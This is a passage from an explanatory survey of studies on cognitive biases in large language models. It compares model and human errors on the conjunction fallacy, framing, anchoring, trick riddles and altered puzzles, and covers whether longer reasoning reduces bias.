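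The result for the conjunction fallacy seems to conflict with Suri and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT still made that error on a new problem. The exact wording probably mattered. The date may have mattered too, because Yax and colleagues retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later and found that their performance had changed, not always for the better.

Yax and colleagues also found that the questions hardest for people were not always the hardest for the models. If the models made mistakes for the same reasons as people, they would probably struggle with the same questions. The mismatch suggests that the models reached similar overall error rates through a different process, but it doesn't show that this process was recognition.

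In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 classic tasks, including the Linda problem, Wason's cards and the hospital problem, and ran each task ten times. They judged the reasoning as well as the answer, and separated the mistakes people usually make from other mistakes. The table shows how many of each model's 120 answers fell into each category.

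| Model | Correct | Human mistake | Other mistake | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Bard (Google) | 71 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 78 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 26 | 20 | 73 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

Only 80 of the 419 wrong answers (19%) were human-like mistakes. Most of the rest involved faulty logic or arithmetic, and some gave a wrong final answer after correct reasoning. Llama 2 13B made fewer human-like mistakes than GPT-4, but it got only a quarter of its answers right.

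One of the tasks was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, although most people think it makes no difference. The problem and its answer are famous. The three Llama models got it right in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 79 of 360 across all the tasks, but at most 14 of the 28 correct answers came with sound reasoning. The models did worse on a version that psychologists had rewritten to make it easier for people, getting 20 of 30 right. They seem to have been remembering the answer much more than working it out.

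The models did not always score lower on the rewritten versions. GPT-4 did worse on the easier version of Wason's task (6 correct out of 10, down from 9), but better on the easier version of a problem about AIDS tests (7, up from 5). With ten runs each, differences this small may be due to chance.

### The Jev decision model

Experiments on Jev provide a more recent comparison between famous and unfamiliar problems. Its developer, TypeSafe AI, calls it a "System One" model, meaning that it makes quick judgments. A user describes a situation and lists the possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each. Its choice is the answer with the highest probability. Jev doesn't write text, so it can't write out its reasoning, and the experiments test only its immediate answers.

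Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, collected 41,500 responses from Jev in autumn 2026. Of these, 25,000 came from a test of whether a car buyer's name, ethnicity or gender affects the price offered, and the differences were very small. The rest came from the CRT and tests of five cognitive biases. For each bias except anchoring, the researchers used a scenario from the original research and an edited one, with the options in more than one order.

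| Test | Original version | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| CRT, three verbal items | All correct | All correct |
| Conjunction | 500 of 500 correct | 0 of 500 correct |
| Framing, took the sure option as a gain, then as a loss | 100%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| Framing, change in the gamble's probability under the loss wording | +34 points | −11 points |
| Sunk cost, refused to invest more | All | All |
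| Zero risk, preferred the greater reduction in harm | All | 83% |

The CRT results show no sign that Jev depended on familiar wording. Jev also answered the three classic numerical items correctly every time. Imperatrice and colleagues adapted only the verbal items, such as one about a runner who overtakes the person in second place (the runner is now second). But in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Jev had also done well on Hagendorff and colleagues' numerical tasks, with and without the trap. A list of options does not by itself reveal the answer, since text-davinci-003 still chose the intuitive answer 73% of the time when Hagendorff and Fabi gave it such a list.

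The conjunction results are very different. Each version asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly every time in the original and incorrectly every time in the edited version, where its stated confidence averaged about 95%. ChatGPT had shown the same contrast in Suri and colleagues' tests.

The result from one edited scenario could be a fluke, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more and collected 15,000 further responses. In 54% of these responses, Jev judged two things together more likely than one of them alone. It was always right in eleven scenarios and always wrong in nine. In two others, reversing the order of the options moved its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Jev clearly had not learned the general rule that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Imperatrice and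 colleagues are right to stop short of claiming that it had memorised the original, because it also solved many of the new scenarios.

Jev's choices show almost no framing effect. In the original scenario it chose the gamble in only 15 of 500 responses to the loss wording and in none to the gain wording. Tversky and Kahneman's students moved by 50 points. The probabilities tell a different story. Jev's confidence in a choice between two options is

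confidence = 2p − 1

where p is the probability of the option it prefers. In the gain version its confidence was about 90%, which puts the sure option at 95% and the gamble at 5%. In the loss version its confidence fell to between 16% and 25%, which puts the gamble at about 40%. The wording moved Jev a long way toward the gamble, as it does people, but not quite far enough to change its choice.

In the edited scenario, the effect reversed, with the loss wording lowering the gamble's probability from about 31% to about 21%. A general tendency to take risks to avoid losses should have raised it in both scenarios. Jev may have learned the human pattern from the many published discussions of the original problem, but with only one scenario of each kind, some other difference in the text could also explain the reversal. It is also unclear what these probabilities mean, because TypeSafe trains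 Jev to match its probabilities to how often its answers prove correct, and a choice between two gambles has no correct answer.

The shifts could still matter, because software can act on the probabilities directly. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer service system that handles a request automatically if the probability is at least 80%. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though Jev's preferred answer stayed the same.

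The remaining tests gave similar results. Jev never agreed to put more money into a failing project, but mentioning money already spent raised the probability of investing by 5 or 6 percentage points in the original version and 9 in the edited one. In the edited zero-risk test, its preference for the option that prevented more harm fell from 99.6% to 65.6% when that option came first. In the anchoring test, the prompt gave the total of two dice before asking for a shoplifter's sentence on a scale from three to nine months. Jev's average sentence was 0.3 months longer after a nine than after a three. Among legal professionals in an earlier experiment, the difference was 2.5 months.

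### When the trap is gone

If models recognise a trick question by its appearance, they should answer as if the trick were still there after someone removes it. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with riddles and logic puzzles instead of the classic bias problems.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers gave both versions of the riddles to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

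| | Genuine riddles, correct | Altered riddles, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell much less than the others'. In 91% of their errors on these riddles, the models invented a trick. The question "How is this possible?" may account for some of the errors because it suggests that something needs explaining, but people who read the same words usually gave the plain answer.

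To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and to get the altered version wrong. This is the most direct evidence that recognition both helped and hurt performance. The researchers ran every model without extended reasoning, so the results don't show how the same models perform with it.

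Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, included models that reason before answering. They made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all become the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the groups and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two groups either stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to take over, the other two groups must both reach zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of three. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and every chameleon becomes maroon.

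A model might fail the trivial version of a puzzle because it can't solve it, not because it remembers the original. To check, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those 64 puzzles for six of the models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
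|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better in the new setting, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle was causing errors. Recognition doesn't explain all of the errors, because o1 recovered only a third of what it had lost, while GPT-4o recovered most. OpenAI's o3, one of the newest models tested, did no worse on the trivial versions of these 64 puzzles than on the originals, but on the full set of 97 its score fell from 88% to 74%.

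Malek and colleagues also read the solutions and found that in 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 reached a wrong answer by repeating the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse than people on the altered ones, where they often gave memorised solutions that no longer applied.

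Longer reasoning can even lead a model to answer the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits would never change. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual growth.

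### A test that would separate recognition from reasoning

These experiments suggest a better test for the CRT. It would vary the trap and the familiarity of the wording separately, as in these four questions:

| | With the trap | Without the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | A kettle and a mug cost $50 together. The kettle costs $30 more than the mug. What does the mug cost? ($10) | A kettle and a mug cost $50 together. The kettle costs $30. What does the mug cost? ($20) |
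| Unfamiliar wording | Fifty people voted, and the winner beat the only other candidate by 30 votes. How many votes did the loser get? (10) | Fifty people voted for one of two candidates, and the winner got 30 votes. How many did the loser get? (20) |

A model that ignores the trap, as text-davinci-003 seemed to, would answer $20 to both questions about the mug. A model that applies a memorised rule to anything resembling the bat and ball problem would answer $10 to both. If a model gets both right but gets the election question with the trap wrong, it probably depends on having seen the template. A model that works from the meaning of the words should get all four questions right across hundreds of such sets.

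No experiment described here covers all four cases. The tests of Jev on Hagendorff and colleagues' tasks cover the top row, and Malek and colleagues' puzzles cover everything except a hard problem in an unfamiliar setting. An experiment covering all four would also need to keep its questions unpublished until after the test. With an open model such as OLMo, whose developers release its training data, researchers could also search that data for each template and check whether the model does better on those that appear more often.

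## Why tasks with correct answers and tasks of preference moved apart

Hagendorff and colleagues tested only questions with correct answers, while Itzhak and colleagues mostly tested choices between gambles or products. This difference may partly explain why the two groups disagree. Bini and colleagues gave both kinds of task to the same models. Newer and larger models did better on questions of belief, which have correct answers, but their answers to questions of preference became more human-like.

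### Twelve models and sixteen questions

Bini and colleagues chose three models from each of four families.

| Developer | Large model | Smaller model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

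These models date from 2023 and 2024, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came out in 2022, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Each model answered each of 16 classic questions 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. Six questions were about preferences and ten about beliefs, including the Linda problem, the two hospitals, Wason's cards and the wheel of fortune. The researchers classified the answers as rational, human-like (the irrational answer most people give) or other. When a question needed two choices, both appeared in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them as completely separate. The answer template put the choice before a short explanation, so the model could not reason in writing before choosing.

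Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each got eight right, and Llama 3 70B got five.

The next table gives the average differences across the four families, in percentage points.

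| | Preference, rational | Preference, human-like | Belief, rational | Belief, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models compared with older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large models compared with smaller ones | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 22-point one. But a model usually gave the same answer in nearly all of its 100 runs, so the preference results depend on little more than six answers per model. The comparison by size is also doubtful for OpenAI's models, because GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 and scored slightly higher on a general knowledge exam.

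### Inconsistency or caution?

A human-like preference is not necessarily irrational, so the six questions need to be considered separately. The table shows the percentage of the four large models' answers that were human-like.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A drive to save $5 | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
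| Money sooner or later | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Known and unknown urns | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An even bet | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Very small chances | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first question is the pair of problems that Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3. In both, the sure option leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000. Three of the four models were inconsistent, always taking the sure option when the problem described gains and the gamble when it described losses. GPT-3's probability of gambling rose only from 0.52 for gains to 0.62 for losses. The framing effect on this pair was therefore much stronger in those three later models, though the two studies used different prompts.

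Bini and colleagues classed a model's choices as rational only if it took the sure option in both versions. They would have classed a model that gambled both times as "other", although its choices would have been just as consistent.

The second question also describes the same outcome in two ways. A shopper is buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, and can save $5 on the calculator by driving five minutes to another branch. People tend to make the trip when the calculator costs $15 but not when it costs $125, although the saving and the drive are the same. GPT-4 usually showed the same pattern, and Gemini and Llama always did.

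Claude's answers to this question were all classified as "other", which is odd. Only four pairs of answers are possible, including the human-like one. If the scoring counted both pairs with matching answers as rational, Claude must have chosen to make the trip only for the expensive calculator. More likely, it gave the same answer both times, and the scoring accepted only one of the matching pairs as rational.

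In the third question, people often take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the value of money by a constant d. The two choices then imply

u(100) > d × u(110)

d³⁰ × u(100) < d³¹ × u(110)

Dividing the second line by d³⁰ gives the opposite of the first, so no constant d fits both choices. The choices are inconsistent only if the discount rate should be constant, which expected utility alone doesn't require. Someone who needs money today might reasonably choose this way.

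The urn question is weaker evidence than its row of 100s suggests. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. The models chose to bet on the known urn whether the winning colour was red or black. If q is the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, a strict preference for the known urn requires q < ½ in the first bet and 1 − q < ½ in the second, which is impossible. But a model that put q at exactly ½ would value the urns equally, and the prompt didn't offer indifference as an answer. Such a model could pick the known urn both times just to break the tie, without being inconsistent. A model that still chose the known urn when the unknown one paid $21 instead of $20 would have shown a real preference.

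The even bet offers a 50% chance of winning $110 and a 50% chance of losing $100. Bini and colleagues treated refusing it as irrational, but a single refusal can't contradict anything. For someone with wealth W and logarithmic utility, a common concave function, the bet is worth taking only if

(W + 110)(W − 100) > W², or W > 1,100

Anyone with less than $1,100 should refuse the bet. A rich person would need an implausibly strong dislike of risk to refuse it, which is why economists associate refusal with loss aversion. But the prompt doesn't specify a level of wealth, and a language model has none.

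The last question is the pair of one-in-a-thousand gambles on $5,000 that Binz and Schulz also used. None of the four models made the choices people usually make.

The first two questions are the clearest tests because only the description differs between their versions. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were inconsistent on both, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B were inconsistent on one each, so caution alone doesn't explain their human-like preferences. The evidence that these preferences increased in later models is much weaker. Claude 3 Opus gave four human-like answers and Claude 2 gave one, but only one of Claude 3 Opus's four came from the first two questions. On these two questions alone, it was therefore at most one question worse than Claude 2.

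### Forecasts and investments

Bini and colleagues also ran two experiments closer to financial work, using the six models that could read charts. In the first, a model saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next ones. Each value followed the rule

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ρ is the share of the last value that carries over and ε is random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast for the next value is 10. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, expecting recent highs and lows to last.

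The three smaller models made this mistake, while the three large ones forecast the next value almost correctly. But the large models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead. They also forecast the next value less accurately after learning the form of the equation, information that doesn't affect people's forecasts. The large models were better at this belief-based task mainly in its simplest version.

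In the second experiment, each model received price charts for 1,000 stocks and chose how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart show gains. The table shows how strongly each model's investment depended on this "visual salience", calculated from the paper's regression. A positive number means the effect was in the same direction as in people.

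| Developer | Smaller model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.011 | −0.002 |
| Anthropic | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Google | −0.030 | −0.008 |

Bini and colleagues conclude that the large models invested more as people do. Scores rose in every model family, though OpenAI's rise was not significant on this measure. But only Claude 3 Opus ended up clearly on the human side of zero. The other two large models had mostly lost a tendency to do the opposite of what people do. It is also debatable whether this tests preferences, since an eye-catching gain could make an investor expect further gains, which is a belief.

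### Eighteen biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) report a similar split in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter to business managers. They used the classic wording of each problem and two business versions, one about inventory and one about other operations, with 30 runs of each condition. According to the abstract, GPT-4 was more accurate on problems with mathematical solutions but more biased on "preference-based problems".

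The detailed results support this only in part. These are eleven of the tests, with the classic wording unless the table mentions other versions.

| Test | Kind | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Fits the split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease and a positive test | Belief | Mostly correct | Always correct | Yes |
| CRT, average score out of 3 | Belief | 2.7 | 3 | Yes |
| Keeping a raffle ticket one wouldn't buy | Preference | No effect | Strong effect | Yes |
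| Avoiding a regret the prompt mentions | Preference | No effect | Strong effect in two of three versions | Yes |
| Avoiding unknown odds | Preference | No effect | Clear effect, reversed in the inventory version | Partly |
| Linda, in a list of eight statements | Belief | Common error | Common error | No |
| Wason's cards | Belief | Mostly poor | Worse, with more human errors | No |
| Inventing 50 random coin tosses | Belief | Correlation of −0.11 | Correlation of −0.34 | No |
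| Disease problem, two wordings | Preference | No framing effect | No framing effect | No |
| Spending more on a failing project | Preference | No effect | No effect | No |
| Waiting for a prize | Preference | Frequent arithmetic errors | Constant interest rate | No |

The raffle result is the best support for the split between tasks with correct answers and tasks of preference. A ticket with a 2.08% chance of winning $70 is worth about $1.46 on average. GPT-4 almost always advised against buying it for $2, but always advised against selling it for the same price. Owning the ticket shouldn't make that much difference to the advice. The effect also appeared in both business versions of the question.

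The regret result is more ambiguous. The prompt describes a student who may have left a car unlocked and is hurrying to a quiz. GPT-4 nearly always advised going back when the prompt emphasized a possible burglary, but never when the prompt emphasized finding the car locked and being late for the quiz. The facts were the same, but a helpful adviser might take the emphasis as a clue to what the student cares about.

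Chen and colleagues also count GPT-4's preference for safer lotteries as irrational, because they judge choices by expected value. As with the even bet, that preference could be simple caution. In the disease problem, GPT-4 preferred the sure option under both wordings, as a consistently cautious chooser should.

On the belief side, the negative correlation means that GPT-4, like people, switched between heads and tails too often when inventing coin tosses. Yet in Bini and colleagues' study, GPT-4 always gave the correct probability for the next toss, so it evidently applied the rule when asked for a probability but not when generating a sequence.

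GPT-4's performance on the Linda problem also differed between the two studies. It was always right when Bini and colleagues asked it to compare two statements, but often wrong when Chen and colleagues asked it to rank eight. A long list makes it harder to notice that one statement contains another, and most of Tversky and Kahneman's doctoral students also got the problem wrong when given one.

GPT-4 mostly made the human error on Wason's cards in Chen and colleagues' study, but always chose correctly in Bini and colleagues' study. Wording can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same four cards and almost the same text. The model version may explain it, since Chen and colleagues used the June 2023 version, while Bini and colleagues list an input limit that only later versions of GPT-4 had. If the version is the reason, GPT-4 went from failing this test to passing it in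 about a year.

In an earlier abstract of the same study, Chen and colleagues instead describe ChatGPT as accurate when a problem is openly mathematical and more biased when it is ambiguous or its logic is implicit. This distinction explains some of the exceptions. Waiting for a prize is a matter of preference, but GPT-4 treated it as a compound interest problem and applied one rate throughout. The Linda problem has a correct answer, but nothing in its list of eight statements suggests a calculation. The raffle doesn't fit, since its odds and prize were both in the prompt.

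### Proposed causes

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human-like preferences may come from a growing reliance on human feedback, and that better beliefs may come from more data and computing power, which help models identify statistical facts. They did not test either explanation.

The first conjecture fits Itzhak and colleagues' finding that the certainty effect was stronger in tuned models. But all twelve models were trained on human feedback, including the older ones with fewer human-like preferences, so the presence of that training can't explain the difference. For the conjecture to hold, the amount or content of the feedback would have to matter, and developers have published little about either.

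Chen's group gives a similar explanation. According to Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be*, they think models absorb biases from their training data, and that human feedback reinforces these biases by rewarding plausible answers over rational ones. The group supports this with one direct comparison, from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model's confidence matched how often it was right before human feedback, but it was overconfident afterwards. Overconfidence is an error of belief, so this evidence also counts against the idea that feedback distorts only preferences.

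Familiarity with the questions could produce the same split. Discussions of the Linda problem explain which answer is correct, so a model that has memorized them will probably answer correctly. Discussions of the $1,000 and $2,000 problems report what most people chose, so a model that has memorized those may repeat the popular choice. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models copy human behaviour even when the text calls it a bias, and that scientific papers about biases may therefore spread them.

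Bini and colleagues tried to correct the models by telling them to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, but this raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. When they instead added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like ones rose by 20.

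Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Mimicry explains the direction of the change better, because the summary describes the choices that became more common. The four-step procedure was also long, but its effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Testing a summary of equal length about something other than human choices would help separate the two explanations.

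## Framing and anchoring in the models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models still show both framing and anchoring effects. Their estimates shift toward a number in the prompt, and many models change a rating or a choice when only the wording changes. Longer reasoning seems to reduce framing errors when a question has a correct answer, but it has not reliably reduced anchoring.

Obada Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, from October 2026, is the most direct test of whether longer reasoning weakens the biases, as it should if a model's reasoning works like system 2 thinking in people. Kraishan used 30 short workplace scenarios, five for each of six biases. He made 12,350 calls to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

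### The signed score

The scenarios come from the 30,000-test benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version, as in Itzhak and colleagues' tests. In one anchoring scenario, a marketing manager decides what share of a resource to spend promoting a new phone package, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. Before that choice, the treatment version includes a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

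Kraishan collected ten answers to each version and calculated a score:

s = k × (treatment average − control average) / (n − 1)

The averages are of option numbers, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Suppose a model's average answer is option 6 (50%) without the anchor and 7.6 (66%) with it. The anchor is higher than the original answer, so k is +1 and the score is

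s = (7.6 − 6) / 10 = +0.16

If the anchor had instead pushed the average down to 4.4, the score would be −0.16. A score of zero means the anchor made no difference on average.

| Bias | What the treatment version changes | Average score | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Mentions a percentage first | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | Gives a failure rate instead of a success rate | −0.336 | Yes |
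| Loss aversion | Swaps the positions of a sure gain and a gamble | −0.586 | No |
| Confirmation (discounting evidence against one's view) | Says the model has already decided | −0.139 | No |
| Escalation (sticking with one's own bad decision) | Says someone else made the decision | −0.070 | No |
| Availability | Adds a recent example of the outcome | −0.035 | No |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were negative in all seven, but only the framing result was consistent enough across its five scenarios to rule out chance.

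### Anchoring

An average score of +0.163 means the anchor moved the models' answers by about 16 percentage points. That is a large effect for a single question, but it is not necessarily irrational. There is no correct share of the budget, and a manager who hears "more than 87%?" might reasonably take it as a hint about what is normal. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had no such reason to use their anchor, because they watched it come from a wheel of fortune.

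Anchoring also seems to depend on whether the model has already learned the answer, as Shaki and colleagues suspected of GPT-3. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, using an index on which 0 means the anchor has no effect and 1 means the estimate follows it completely. On general knowledge questions, the median was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, compared with about 0.49 for people. Telling the model that it was in an anchoring experiment didn't reduce the effect. The paper notes that the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, so using it may have been sensible.

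Whether a model resists an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, and followed them when they were unsure but right.

A number in a prompt can also pull a model away from evidence it could check. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models looked for errors in passages of text, and some prompts gave a misleadingly low count. On the paper's index of sensitivity to this number, GPT-5.4 scored 1.93, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.07 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.75. Gemini 3.1 scored only 0.12, partly because it kept undercounting regardless of the prompt. The models could have checked the count against the passage, although it might be reasonable to trust a user's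 count. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4o, which is evidence against a steady decline in anchoring.

The direction of the anchoring effect varies by task. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) showed eight models an earlier opinion about pieces of code, then asked them whether the code had security flaws. Six moved toward the opinion, a GPT model moved away from it, and a Mistral model did one or the other depending on how firmly the prompt stated the opinion. These anchors were verdicts, so the test is only loosely related to anchoring on a number.

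### Framing, and a possible error of sign

The benchmark's framing scenarios require a rating. For example, a manager might rate a delivery service on a seven-point scale after reading that 80% of parcels arrived on time, or that 20% arrived late. The task involves no gamble, so it is closer to the medicine rating that Suri and colleagues requested from ChatGPT than to the disease problem. Kraishan's average of −0.336 corresponds to a difference of two points on the scale. Taken at face value, this average means the models rated the service higher when told about the late parcels.

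A model with a reversed framing effect is still inconsistent. If 80% on time deserves a 3, so does 20% late, and a model that gives the latter a 5 violates invariance just as much as one that makes the opposite error. A model that ignored the wording would show no effect in either direction. Someone who checked only for the human pattern would miss the reversed effect and might wrongly conclude that the wording didn't matter.

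The reversal conflicts with the results of Malberg and colleagues, whose 20 models averaged +0.41 for framing. Kraishan points to differences between the studies. His models were mostly newer, he used only five of the benchmark's framing items, and he averaged ten answers at a temperature of one, while Malberg and colleagues took single answers at a temperature of zero. He also suggests that training newer models on people's preferences may have made them overcorrect for the framing bias they once had.

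A simpler explanation is that the two studies subtracted in opposite orders. Malberg and colleagues' usual formula is

m = k × (control − treatment) / larger of the two

Their control version uses the positive wording, which people rate higher, so k must be +1 for a human-like effect to count as positive. Kraishan subtracts the control from the treatment. Suppose a model gives the delivery service a 5 with the positive wording and a 3 with the negative wording, as a person might. If k is +1 in both formulas, the scores are

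Malberg and colleagues: (5 − 3) / 5 = +0.40

Kraishan: (3 − 5) / 6 = −0.33

These are close to the averages the two studies reported, so the models may have behaved the same way in both. The same error would also give human-like confirmation, escalation and availability effects a negative sign. Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, but he doesn't list the values of k, so the error is only a possibility. Other researchers can check using the code and data he released. Until someone does, the size of the framing effect is better supported than its direction.

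The loss aversion score has a different problem. The model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble with an even chance of winning a larger sum or losing the same amount as the sure gain. The two versions of the question offer the same options in opposite order, and a model gets an extreme score by preferring the same option both times. A model that always took the gamble would therefore look very biased even though its choices were consistent, while one that always chose the first option listed would score zero.

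The benchmark also overstates the case for the gamble. If the sure gain is a and the larger prize is λ times as much, the gamble is worth on average

½λa − ½a = ½(λ − 1)a

Malberg and colleagues require λ to be above 2 and describe the gamble as better on average, but by this formula it is better only when λ is above 3.

### A vote on who survives

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect of wording in tests of 82 models from 11 families. The models had to imagine taking part in a vote where anyone who chooses A survives, but anyone who chooses B survives only if enough other people also choose B.

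One prompt describes the risk to the individual ("If you choose option A, you will survive"), and the other describes the result for the group (if more than half choose B, "everyone will survive"). Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the individual wording and 68.8% of responses to the group wording.

| Family | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, group wording |
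|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |

The percentages count refusals and unclear answers as not choosing B. Excluding those answers, the Claude models chose A every time under the individual wording and B every time under the group wording. Only the DeepSeek models showed no statistically significant change.

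This is strong evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence that the models are irrational. The best choice depends on what other people do, and they presumably read the same prompt. A voter who expects the group wording to persuade others to choose B has more reason to think that B will win, and less to fear from choosing it. The models' own votes fit that reasoning, because B would have lost under the individual wording and won under the group wording. The prompts also differ slightly in content. Only the individual wording says that every living human is voting, and only the group wording leaves out what happens if exactly half choose B.

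Both prompts mention living and dying, so this is also not a framing effect in the narrow sense of gains and losses. The Jev test is a closer match to the disease problem, and in it the loss wording changed the model's probabilities but almost never its choice.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Kraishan tested models that could reason privately before answering. He requested different limits on the length of this reasoning and recorded how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the models actually used. The table shows the averages.

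| Model | Reasoning off | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Always on | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | Always on | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The limits had little to do with how much the models reasoned. Claude stayed well below the higher limits, GPT-5.1 used the same small number of tokens at all three settings, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens used, and measured the size of the bias, ignoring its direction.

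The bias did not reliably shrink in any model as reasoning increased. For Claude, it changed by +0.003 with each doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. For GPT-5.1, it rose slightly, but that model either reasoned for about 117 tokens or not at all, so the effect of longer reasoning wasn't tested. Kraishan also compared each reasoning model with a version that didn't reason, or with a similar model from the same family. The average bias was 0.031 higher with reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

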